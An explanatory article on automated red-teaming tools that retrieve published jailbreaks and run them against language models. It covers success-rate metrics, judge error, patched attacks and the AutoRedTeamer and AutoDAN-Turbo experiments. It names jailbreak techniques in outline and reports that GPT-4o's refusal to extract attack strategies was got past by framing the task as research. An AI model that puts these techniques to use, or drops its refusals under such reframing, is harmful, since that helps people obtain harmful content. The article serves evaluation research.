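# Attack generators that retrieve published jailbreaks from the open web

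## What a retrieving attack generator is and what counts as a new attack

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures. People used to do most of this by hand, but programs now do much of it. Some of these programs use published jailbreaks instead of inventing their own. A program that searches research papers, code repositories and forums for jailbreaks, turns them into runnable tests and tries them on a model is called a retrieving attack generator, or retrieving generator for short.

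An automated test has three roles. The attack generator produces the inputs, and the target model is the model being tested, which responds to them. A judge decides whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. The judge is usually another language model, but it can be a person.

### Counting successes

The usual result of a test is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. In the notation of Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, an attack is a transformation τ that turns a plain harmful request P into a new input. The target L responds, and the judge J returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. For N requests and one attempt at each,

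$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(L(\tau(P_i)),\,P_i\big)$$

Measured robustness is one minus this rate.

Most tests use a whole suite of attacks, and then a different number becomes tempting: the any-attack rate, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack in the suite succeeds. With K attacks it is

$$\text{any-attack rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{1\le k\le K} J\big(L(\tau_k(P_i)),\,P_i\big)$$

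The success rate over all attempts and the any-attack rate can differ widely. If ten attacks are each tried on the same 100 requests and each breaks a different five, the success rate over all 1,000 attempts is 5%, but the any-attack rate is 50%. Papers often report both as "ASR". *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), for instance, defines ASR as the share of requests for which the best attempt passes the judge's threshold, which is an any-attack rate.

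Repeated tries alone can produce a high any-attack rate. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They chose 392 because an earlier study gave its own method 392 tries per request and a rival method one, then reported success rates of 89% and 31%. They also sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to the small model Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with very random sampling. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests, though many requests in the set were mild.

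Two further details move the number. One is what happens to attempts without a verdict. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Skill*, a system that converts jailbreak papers into tests, planned 1,960 attempts and got 1,490 successes, 271 failures and 199 attempts with no clear result. That is 76.0% of what they planned and 84.6% of what the judge could decide. The other is the judge's own error. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

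$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of real failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because its mistakes run in different directions, one system scores 46% and the other 60%.

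### Four ways to get attacks

The simplest source of attacks is a fixed list of templates, which are texts with a gap for the harmful request. A tester needs the list and enough access to send each filled-in template once. A list that runs unchanged on every model is a static suite. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), produced for the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, applies twelve known attacks from research papers, practitioner reports and community submissions to 264 requests. The team developed no new techniques and keeps the list secret, partly so that developers cannot tune their models to it.

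To optimise an attack against a target, a program sends an input, measures how close the target came to complying, changes the input and repeats. Methods that follow the model's gradients need its weights. Others need only its replies, but sometimes need a great many of them. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, counted 26 model calls per test case for one method of this type and 762 for another. Any attack adjusted to a particular model or defence in this way is an adaptive attack.

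A language model can also write attacks from a description of the goal. This doesn't require access to the target's weights, but the attacking model must be capable and must not refuse the task. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda co-wrote a study of such an agent at the security firm Dreadnode. He says in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the attacking model sometimes refused because it treated the operator's objective as harmful. The study used Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, a more compliant model, as both attacker and judge.

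Retrieval requires a published source with enough detail to work from, a way to search for it, and an agent that can read and usually program. The target is not needed until the first trial run. An attack counts as retrieved if its idea came from a published source, however the final input is made. For example, a retrieved paper may describe an optimisation method, which the tool must then run against the target. Retrieved attacks are also hard to separate from model-written ones, because a model trained on web text has presumably been trained on many published jailbreaks, and nobody can easily tell which of its ideas came from them.

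### The retrieval loop

Retrieving generators differ in their engineering, but they all repeat five steps. They find a source, extract the technique, implement it, validate it, and store it. AutoRedTeamer applies these steps to research papers, *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies them to papers together with their code, and the web service ROGUE applies them to forums and social media too. Paper2Skill is a useful example because Wu and colleagues measured several of the steps separately.

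To find a source, the generator queries an academic index, a code host or a search engine and discards irrelevant results. Extracting the technique is harder, because a source usually mixes the technique, which is the idea behind an attack, with the wording, which is one text that carries it out. In Paper2Skill, a language model reads the paper and fills in a structured record of what the attack aims at, when it applies, its steps in order, when to stop, and which passage of the paper supports each claim. The record separates the fixed steps from whatever may vary, such as the scenario or the phrasing.

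The parts of a paper that the model reads strongly affect how well its attacks work. Wu and colleagues gave their system different excerpts of the same nine papers and tried the resulting attacks on GPT-4o, with 180 attempts per type of excerpt. Attacks built from excerpts of the beginning, middle and end of a paper succeeded 60.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for an opening passage under the same length limit and 42.8% for a single well-chosen paragraph from the method section. A tool that skims abstracts will therefore build weaker versions of the published attacks.

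A generator can implement an attack as a program, as in Jailbreak Foundry, or as a package of instructions that a language model follows, as in Paper2Skill. Making the package took about 33,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which models process text) per paper, and applying it took about 70,000 more for each test case. The shared format also makes some implementations less faithful to the original attack. Paper2Skill prepares all the messages of a conversation in advance, so an attack that depends on reacting to the target's replies loses that part unless someone adds it.

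Validating a copy means checking whether it runs, whether it is faithful to the source and whether it works, and a copy can pass one check but fail another. In one trial of 30 packages from ten papers, Wu and colleagues' scoring models rated fidelity to the published methods at about 88 out of 100 and found at least one severe error in 10% of the packages. Wu and colleagues also compared success rates for six other attacks with those in the original papers. The averages were nearly equal, at 72.7% and 72.9%, but individual attacks ranged from 34 points below the published rate to 37.5 points above it. A shortfall of that size could mean a bad copy, a stricter judge or a target that has changed since publication. A much higher rate is also a problem, because the copy may have become a different attack.

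The last step saves the working attack in a library for later use. Wen and colleagues store each attack with a note on when it applies and a running record of how well it has worked in each category of harm. Their planner tries the most promising entries first.

The tool draws on three kinds of sources. Research papers explain how an attack works and report a success rate, which the tool can check its own copy against. Code repositories supply details that papers leave out, such as default settings, and some are just collections of prompts. Community posts are the least orderly. JailbreakChat, a site that ran from early 2023 to 2024, let users upload jailbreaks and vote them up or down, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats the net vote as a signal of how well a jailbreak had worked over time. Such posts often contain little beyond the wording of the prompt, so the tool has to infer the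 technique.

Public material of this quality is enough to jailbreak some current models. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that some of its successful jailbreaks used building blocks from forums and repositories that a person could find in about fifteen minutes.

### Four meanings of "new"

Developers of these tools often report how many new attacks they find. "New" has at least four meanings, depending on what the attack is compared with.

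| Meaning | Compared with | What a tester needs in order to check |
|---|---|---|
| New to the tool's database | Attacks the tool has already stored | The tool's own records |
| New to the target's defences | Attacks the developer has already acted on | The developer's records, or indirect tests |
| New to the public record | Everything anyone has published | A thorough search of papers, code and posts |
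| New as a technique | Every known idea for an attack, published or not | Expert judgement |

Suppose a bookshop runs a chat assistant whose one rule is never to give away the ending of a detective novel. In March a customer writes on a forum that the assistant will name the culprit as the answer to a crossword clue. Years earlier, a paper had described hiding a question inside a puzzle. In June the developer trains the assistant to refuse such crosswords. In September a retrieving generator first finds the forum post and saves it. The attack is new to the tool's database but old in the other three senses. If the developer had never seen the post, the attack would also be new to the target's defences and would probably work, but it would still have been public since March.

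Tools tend to count an attack as new if it is new to their database, which is the easiest kind of newness to count. ROGUE's "novel attacks" appear to be new in this sense, and AutoRedTeamer rates papers partly by how far they differ from its existing library. JailbreakSkill extends its library by refining an attack, combining several, or "discovery", the most ambitious of the three. Even discovery is defined relative to the library, since it means adding a procedure for a type of failure that the library does not yet cover. Such a procedure may be original, but establishing that would require comparing it with the literature, which is much larger than the library.

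Whether an attack is new to the public record depends on whether one counts wordings or techniques. Paper2Skill writes a fresh text for every request, so almost every input it sends is unpublished, but every technique it uses comes from a paper. Counting wordings would make any retrieving generator seem to produce an endless supply of new attacks. If one counts techniques, retrieval alone cannot add to the public record, and the tool would also have to combine or alter what it found. Dheekonda describes a related limit of agents that work from known attacks, which is that skilled people still do better on novel chains of exploits and on systems with "limited prior attack history".

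A developer may also already know about an attack that has never been published. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who attacked deployed safeguards through Anthropic's bug bounty programme or at the British and American AI safety institutes. A tool that searches the web will not find such attacks while they stay private. Because a developer can learn of an attack before it is published, the attack's age, measured from publication to the test, is only a rough guide to how long the developer has known about it.

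### How developers patch an attack

A patched attack is a published attack that the target's developer has since blocked. The quickest patch is a filter, separate from the model, that checks inputs or outputs for the attack's wording. It stops exact and near copies, but a reworded version of the same technique may get past it.

Training on examples of the technique covers more attacks. The developer collects instances of the attack, generates variations and trains either the model or a filter to reject the whole group. *Rapid Response* (2024) examines a fast version in which a language model turns a few observed jailbreaks into many variants, with up to 1,000 generation attempts per attack strategy. Better variants made the defence more effective. The risk is that the system learns to recognise the form of the attack and ignores the request inside it. Maple and colleagues point out that such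 a system may reject even a harmless prompt that has the features of a jailbreak. Three of their eight systems gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain form. The possible explanations they consider include refusal of the form, real robustness, failure to understand the transformed request and errors in judging.

General improvements in safety training can also stop attacks that nobody has specifically patched. A model that has become better at working out what a request would lead to may refuse an old jailbreak that its developer never looked at, and some that nobody has published yet.

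All three look the same from outside because the target refuses in each case. Wu and colleagues ran tests built from 30 published attacks on three models, and the success rate was 90.6% on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 31.3% on GPT-5.5 and 11.4% on Claude Opus 4.8. These figures show large differences in resistance to public techniques, but not which kind of defence produced them. An attack can also fail for reasons other than a defence. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, among models of up to a billion parameters, a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another trained separately with the same data recipe.

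A tester can narrow down why the target blocked an attack. If a reworded version succeeds, the defence probably depended on the wording. If the target also refuses a harmless request in the same disguise, it has probably learned to refuse the disguise itself. General improvement is harder to recognise because the test requires attacks that the developer cannot have seen, and a generator that retrieves published attacks is poorly suited to supplying them.

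## How known and patched attacks distort a robustness score

As a retrieving generator's library grows, some of its attacks become outdated, because developers can read the same papers and forums. They patch some attacks and leave others open. The reported success rate therefore depends on the mix of patched and unpatched attacks as well as on the model, and that mix can make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

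### The mean over a mixed suite

Suppose a tester runs every attack in a suite on the same requests. A share $w$ of the attacks is patched and the rest are open, meaning that the developer has not blocked them. If the patched attacks succeed at an average rate $s_p$ and the open ones at $s_o$, the mean success rate over all attempts is

$$\text{ASR} = w\,s_p + (1-w)\,s_o$$

A suite of 30 published attacks might contain 24 that the developer has patched, which still succeed 2% of the time, and six unpatched ones that succeed 60% of the time. The mean success rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 60% = 13.6%, so measured robustness, which is 100% minus that rate, is 86.4%. If the developer then patches five of the six remaining attacks and these also drop to 2%, the mean falls to 3.9% and measured robustness rises to 96.1%, but an attacker who uses the last unpatched attack still succeeds 60% of the time.

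The mean can also fall without any change to the model. If the generator adds 30 more patched attacks from older papers to the original suite, the mean drops from 13.6% to 7.8%. Two scores from the same tool, taken a few months apart, are therefore hard to compare unless the tester ran the same attacks both times.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a more general reason why patched attacks add so little. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a test produces a harmful response from an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so from an acceptably safe one. If the test finds nothing, the evidence for safety, in bits, is

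$$\kappa = \left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

where one bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. A test that succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones yields 3.17 bits when it finds nothing, which cuts the odds by a factor of nine. A test that succeeds on 90% of both yields zero. A patched attack has the same defect at the other end of the scale. If it succeeds 2% of the time on any model whose developer has blocked it, however weak the model's other defences, its failure is no evidence about those defences.

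Running more attempts helps less than it seems to. Kaur calculates that no harmful responses to 520 independent prompts would put the harm rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. But attempts that share a technique tend to succeed or fail together. With $n$ attempts in groups of $m$ and a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the effective number of attempts is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

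Running 30 attacks on 100 requests each produces 3,000 attempts. If the outcomes of attempts using the same attack have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 attempts provide about as much information as 275 independent ones. That information covers only the 30 attacks in the suite, so Kaur also asks evaluators to report success rates on families of attacks held back from the developer.

### Mean against best attack

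Researchers encountered this problem with image classifiers before they studied jailbreaks of language models. They often reported a classifier's error rate under each of several attacks and took many low rates as a sign of a strong defence. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, imagines a model with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. The two low rates do not make the model secure, because an attacker will use the third attack and "not a random attack drawn from a long list of mostly ineffective attacks".

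The success rate of the best single attack is a better summary, but it can still be far too low. In Goodfellow's extreme case, each of $n$ attacks breaks a different one of $n$ inputs. The best attack has a success rate of $1/n$, although an attacker who tries them all breaks every input. Goodfellow therefore recommends choosing the strongest attack for each input and then averaging, which gives the any-attack rate. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends the same, and adds that in practice the success rate of the best single attack is often very close to the any-attack rate.

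The three measures respond differently to the five patches in the example:

| | Before the patches | After the patches |
|---|---|---|
| Open attacks | 6 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Mean success rate | 13.6% | 3.9% |
| Best single attack | 60% | 60% |
| Any-attack rate, if attacks succeed independently | over 99% | 78% |

In the last row, patching five of the six open attacks may have protected some requests completely. It did if the attacks worked on different requests, but not if all six worked on the same 60% of requests, because the sixth still breaks them all. A tester can tell these cases apart only by keeping the result of each attack on each request.

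The measure that matters most depends on what the attacker can do. The any-attack rate assumes that the attacker can try many attacks on one request and see which one works. Goodfellow points out that a service may ban an account that does this. The assumption is realistic for an open-weight model, because someone with a copy of the weights can experiment in private.

### How a robust model can look unsafe

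The any-attack rate has a weakness of its own, which is that one false alarm is enough to mark a request as broken. Imagine a model that never fails and a judge that wrongly reports a success for 2% of its responses. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per request over 30 attacks is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{30}\approx 45\%$$

From the same responses, the tester could report a robustness of 98% using the mean or 55% using the any-attack rate, when the true figure is 100%. With 100 attacks, the any-attack rate would rise from 45% to 87%. The judge's false-positive rate would have to be under 0.2% to keep the any-attack rate below 5% with 30 attacks. These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent, which is the worst plausible case. If the judge made its mistakes on the same few requests every time, the any-attack rate would be much closer to 2%.

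Results in *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a false-positive rate of 2% is plausible. The paper compared judging methods on 330 GPT-4o mini responses to jailbreak attempts, none of which was an outright refusal. The reported precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 2% for the paper's own method, 21% for a prompt-based judge from the HarmBench benchmark and 91% for the judge used in another benchmark, JailbreakRadar. The JailbreakRadar judge tended to accept any response that sounded willing, whether or not it contained what the request asked for. The sample was hard to judge because it contained no plain refusals, which nearly any judge can recognise. If one failed attack in ten gets something other than a plain refusal, a judge that wrongly accepts 21% of those responses has an overall false-positive rate of about 2%.

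Attacks that generate many responses are especially prone to false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The responses came from four open-weight models under five attacks, one of which made up to 10,000 attempts per request. By the paper's counts, the labellers agreed that only 1,437 of the responses (22%) were harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but the lowest harm score was the most common, which fits the counts.) On a balanced sample of the responses, four other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. The many-attempt attack benefited disproportionately from these errors. A suite of 30 retrieved attacks makes far fewer attempts, but a tester who reports its any-attack rate selects flagged responses in the same way.

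Counting answers to allowed requests as jailbreaks makes a model look less robust than it is, as a lenient judge does. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from a published jailbreak study, all meant to break OpenAI's usage policy. They found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed.

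If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can correct the mean. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, turns the earlier formula for the expected success rate around:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For the model that never fails, the measured rate and the false-positive rate are both 2%, so the corrected rate is zero. The tester estimates the two error rates by having people label a sample of responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that uncorrected judge errors raise low rates and lower high ones. In its example, a judge accepts 30% of the answers it should reject and rejects 10% of those it should accept. The measured rate would then be 30% when the true rate is zero, and 90% when it is 100%. On well-defended models, most of the error therefore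 comes from false positives.

One correction may not suit every model or attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. They recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack method. The formula corrects a mean, so the any-attack rate needs more care. The simplest remedy is to have a person check the flagged responses for each request before counting the request as broken.

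### Selected attacks and missing filters

Generators often keep only the attacks that work. AutoRedTeamer tests each new attack and adds it to the library only if it reaches a minimum success rate. This makes sense for a tool meant to find failures, but it changes what the mean measures. In the first version of the example, a threshold of 30% would discard all 24 patched attacks and raise the mean from 13.6% to 60%, which is a fair estimate of how well the open attacks work but far too high for published attacks in general.

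Selecting attacks by their trial results also favours lucky ones. Suppose many attacks each have a true success rate of 25%, and the tool tries each one on ten requests and keeps those with at least three successes. About 47% of them pass, with an average success rate of 37% in the trial. Reporting the trial results would overstate their success rate by 12 points. The same problem affects the best single attack in a suite, since the highest of 30 measured rates is probably partly due to chance. Running the selected attacks again on fresh requests removes this error.

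A tester can also make a product look weaker by testing the model without the filters around it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran ten attacks on seven models and checked the prompts and responses with several filters. Nearly every attack was detectable by at least one filter. On the small open model Mistral 7B, an adaptive attack succeeded for 99% of requests without a filter, but on average over six filters, 4% of its attempts got past both the input and output checks. Another attack, which disguises the request as a programming task, succeeded for 42% of requests, but 31% of its attempts escaped detection.

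These attacks were built to beat models and had not been tuned to the filters, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The models are also old. Still, testing a model without its filters can greatly overstate how often an attack would work on the product. If anyone can download the weights and run them without filters, the model alone is the right thing to test.

### Faulty copies

A badly implemented attack causes the opposite error and inflates the robustness score. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a paper on attacks on image classifiers, cites earlier work showing that evaluators can mistake a failed attack for real robustness. Generators that retrieve published attacks run this risk whenever a paper comes without code and they have to guess some of the settings.

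The damage from a faulty copy depends on which attack it reproduces. If, in the suite after the five patches, a faulty copy makes the last open attack succeed only 5% of the time, the mean success rate falls from 3.9% to 2.1%. That change looks small, but the best attack's success rate falls from 60% to 5%, so the model's only serious weakness disappears from the report. The best-attack rate is closer than the mean to what an attacker can achieve, but it may depend entirely on one piece of code.

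When a test finds nothing, Kaur proposes running it on a positive control, a model already known to have the weakness. For a retrieved attack, the obvious choice is an open-weight model on which the original paper reported success, because nobody can have patched that copy of the weights since. If the attack also fails on that model under the original settings and judge, the implementation is probably at fault. If it works there but fails on the current target, a patch becomes more likely, though the two models may differ in other ways.

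### Estimating what a search has not found

These measures all describe attacks that the tool already has. To judge whether the tool has searched enough, a tester also needs to know how often further searching would find something new. Statisticians have a simple estimate for this. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre.

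Count every useful source the search returns as one find, including sources that describe a technique already in the library. If $n$ is the number of finds and $f_1$ the number of techniques found exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

$$P(\text{next find is new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If we remove one find from the record, its technique will be missing from the rest only if it was found once. So $f_1/n$ is the share of finds that would have been new if they had come last.

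Suppose a generator has retrieved 200 jailbreaks covering 60 techniques, of which 18 appeared once and nine appeared twice. The chance that the next jailbreak uses a new technique is about 18/200, or 9%. A related formula estimates the total number of techniques the search could reach as $60 + 18^2/(2\times 9) = 78$. If the generator later reaches 500 jailbreaks with only five techniques seen once, the chance of a new one falls to 1%, and more searching of the same kind will find few new techniques.

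The estimate is rough with so few finds. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same kind of estimate to study rare facts in training data, quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution. For 200 finds, it guarantees only that the estimate is within about 36 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. Another result shows that the mean squared error is below $1/n$, so the typical error is at most about seven points, which is still large beside an estimate of 9%.

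Software testing offers far larger samples. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to find bugs. Böhme counted the different paths that inputs took through an image-processing library, rather than techniques. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it had tried 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the chance was below 1 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes. Since an undiscovered bug would have to lie on an undiscovered path, the chance of finding a new path was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would reveal a detectable bug.

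The method is harder to apply to jailbreaks. Someone has to decide when two sources describe the same technique, because counting each wording as a separate technique would keep the estimate near 100%. Reposts lower the estimate, since 50 copies of one famous jailbreak add 50 finds but no new technique. The estimate also assumes that the chance of finding each technique stays roughly constant. Böhme's fuzzer broke this assumption by concentrating on inputs that had led to new discoveries, though the estimates still performed reasonably well. In a jailbreak search, the chances shift when the generator changes its queries and as people publish new attacks.

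A technique that is new to the tool may have been patched long ago, so for a robustness test it is more useful to count the techniques that appeared once and also worked on the target. If three of the 18 did, the chance that the next find is both new and effective is about 3/200, or 1.5%.

The main limit is that the estimate covers only what the search could find. Böhme compares a fuzzer to a light trap, which gives no information about insects that light does not attract. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme adds that the remaining risk applies to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. For a retrieving generator, that means an attacker who searches the same public sources. The search never finds private attacks, so their number does not affect $f_1/n$.

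Private jailbreaks may stay out of reach of generators that search the web for a long time. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in software security research, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days (software flaws their makers don't yet know about) each year. Jailbreaks may be easier to rediscover, since trying one takes little more than typing, but the estimate is a reason not to assume that private attacks soon become public.

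Comparing separate sources does not solve the problem either. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies this method, called capture-recapture, to AI agents' actions that are missing from logs. A tester could apply it to jailbreaks by comparing papers with forums. If papers describe 40 techniques, forums describe 30 and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, but forum users read papers and researchers collect forum posts. This copying increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, which would be 48 if 25 techniques appeared in both. A technique that its owner never publishes would also be missing from both lists.

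## Controlled experiments: attack agents with and without published methods

To find out whether published jailbreaks improve an attack agent, a tester can run the same agent with and without them, against the same target and with the same number of attempts. Counting the techniques a search has found does not measure this improvement. A language model has presumably read many jailbreaks in training, so a library of them might add little.

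A few research groups have compared attack agents with and without published methods, but none of the comparisons fully isolates the methods' effect. An agent without a library still has what its model learned in training, and the two runs often differ in other ways. The experiments also differ in how the agent gets the published methods. AutoRedTeamer retrieves them itself, while in other experiments people collected and prepared them in advance.

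### Adding retrieved attacks to a small library

Zhou and colleagues built AutoRedTeamer from two agents, one that collects attacks and one that uses them. The collecting agent queries Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for the abstracts of jailbreak papers from the past year. It scores each paper on how novel the method is, how much it differs from the attacks already in the library, and how well it reportedly worked on models like the target. It then writes proposals based on the papers that score well. Some proposals reproduce published attacks that need only the target's replies, and others combine principles from the papers in new ways.

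Claude 3.5 Sonnet then turns each proposal into Python code with a standard interface. The agent tests the code on part of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and revises it if fewer than 30% of the attempts succeed. Attacks that pass go into the library with their success rates.

During a test, the other agent chooses an attack for each request, checks the result, and may apply another attack on top. Its memory stores earlier requests with the attacks it used on them, each attack's success rate and cost, and the sequence of attacks it has tried on the current request. For each new request, it looks up similar earlier ones to see which combinations of attacks worked.

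The library began with four known attacks. PAIR uses one language model to keep rewriting a request until another complies, and ArtPrompt disguises sensitive words as pictures made of text characters. The other two were a set of human-written jailbreaks and one public prompt by a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny.

Zhou and colleagues write that the agent added eight attacks to these, but their appendix lists 13. Nine are styles of rewriting, such as role play, technical jargon or appeals to authority. They appear to correspond to the "mutations" that the main text credits to an earlier method, Rainbow Teaming. Two come from other published work. One of them gives the target worked examples, and the other puts the request in the past tense. Of the remaining two, one relies on obscure cultural references and the other hides the request in an encoded puzzle. Zhou and colleagues call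 only these last two novel, so by their own account at most two of the eight attacks were new.

Even those two attacks closely resemble published ones. ArtPrompt, already in the starting library, also encodes sensitive words. The appendix describes the cultural attack as moving a request into new languages or cultural contexts, and researchers had published translation-based jailbreaks by 2023. The two attacks were new to the library, which is the weakest of the four meanings of "new".

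### Retrieval against exploration

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 240 HarmBench requests and four now-outdated models. They compared it with *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an agent that retrieves nothing. It discovers jailbreak strategies without human-supplied candidates and reuses what it has learned. The comparison also includes TAP, which searches through a branching tree of rewritten prompts, and Pliny's prompt on its own.

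| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model calls before the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 96% | 28% | 82 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 76% | 96% | 2% | about 60,000 |
| TAP | 60% | 66% | 88% | 5% | none |
| Pliny's prompt alone | 63% | 37% | 91% | 14% | none |

In Zhou and colleagues' results, the retrieval-based AutoRedTeamer had a higher success rate than AutoDAN-Turbo on Llama and a much higher one on Claude. AutoDAN-Turbo did better on GPT-4o, by 76% to 69%, and the two tied on Mixtral. These figures contradict the paper's caption, which says AutoRedTeamer had a higher success rate on all four models.

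On Claude, a static public prompt from AutoRedTeamer's starting library already succeeded 14% of the time by itself, and AutoRedTeamer doubled that rate. Some of the gain may come from making more attempts, since AutoRedTeamer used about 12 model calls per request. More calls alone can't explain all of it, because TAP used 723 per request and reached only 5%.

The clearest advantage of retrieval here is that it takes fewer model calls. AutoDAN-Turbo needed about 60,000 calls to develop its strategies, while AutoRedTeamer needed 82 to add its attacks, because other people had already done most of the exploration and published the results.

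Attacks drawn from a varied library also held up better against defences. Zhou and colleagues tested several defences on Llama. The strongest, which adds a protective text optimised against attacks, cut PAIR's success rate from 60% to 7% and AutoRedTeamer's from 82% to 39%. This fits the idea that blocking one technique leaves others usable, although AutoRedTeamer also had the advantage of choosing and combining its attacks.

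### What AutoRedTeamer's ablation can show

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much that part contributed. Zhou and colleagues ran AutoRedTeamer on Llama with different libraries:

| Library | Starting attacks | Retrieved attacks | Invented attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks only | Yes | No | No | 75% |
| Agent-proposed attacks only | No | Yes | Yes | 78% |
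| Full library | Yes | Yes | Yes | 82% |
| Starting and retrieved attacks | Yes | Yes | No | Not reported |
| Starting and invented attacks | Yes | No | Yes | Not reported |

The text of the March 2025 preprint gives 86% for the full library, while the table and the main results give 82%. The lower figure is probably right, because it better fits the abstract of the version that Zhou and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025, which still reports a 20% higher success rate on Llama. Relative to AutoDAN-Turbo's 67%, 82% is a 22% improvement and 86% would be a 28% improvement.

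The ablation shows that the agent can assemble a useful library from papers, but not how much its invented attacks added. Measuring that would require the two runs missing from the table. Zhou and colleagues take the 78% as a sign that the agent can discover effective strategies independently, but "agent-proposed" covers both retrieved and invented attacks, and by their own description most were retrieved.

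The differences are also small. If the ablation used the same 240 requests as the main test, 82% and 75% correspond to 197 and 180 broken requests. Treating the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times0.18}{240}+\frac{0.75\times0.25}{240}}\approx 3.7\text{ points}$$

so the seven-point gain is just under two standard errors. The three-point gap between agent-proposed and human attacks is well within chance. Using the same requests in every run probably makes the true error somewhat smaller, but one would need the results for each request to calculate it. Another sign of noise is that Zhou and colleagues give three different success rates for ArtPrompt on Llama in different parts of the paper: 32%, 39% and 40%.

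Two other results suggest that the retrieved attacks were not the main reason for the system's success. Zhou and colleagues took the ten best combinations of attacks from the agent's memory and tested each separately on Llama. The best combined Pliny's prompt with ArtPrompt, both of which were in the library from the start, and reached 83%, about the same as the full system. That figure is probably a little high because it is the best of ten measured rates, but it still shows that two known attacks could do roughly as well as the whole library.

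How the agent chose attacks mattered far more than the library did. On GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 69% to 43% when Zhou and colleagues removed the memory, and to 12% when the system picked attacks at random. Random selection did much worse than Pliny's prompt alone (37%), although that prompt was in the library. A retrieving generator can evidently have a strong attack in its library and still perform badly because it picks a worse one or weakens the strong one by adding another.

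### Giving published strategies to an agent that explores

AutoDAN-Turbo allows a cleaner comparison because Liu and colleagues ran it with and without strategies designed by people. Against the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, they report that the agent had a success rate of 88.5% when it explored from scratch and 93.4% when it was also given the human strategies. The 4.9-point gain is small, but the success rate was already high, and the share of failures fell from 11.5% to 6.6%.

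The experiment did not test finding attacks, since people supplied the strategies. Its result suggests that the strategies an agent develops through long exploration overlap considerably with published methods. An agent that had already worked out its own strategies still benefited from the published ones, but did not need them on that model.

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker published methods from the start. They had GPT-4o extract strategies from ten jailbreak papers and any accompanying code. GPT-4o sometimes refused, but it usually complied once they described the task as research. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 then used the strategies to write attacks on a specially hardened open model.

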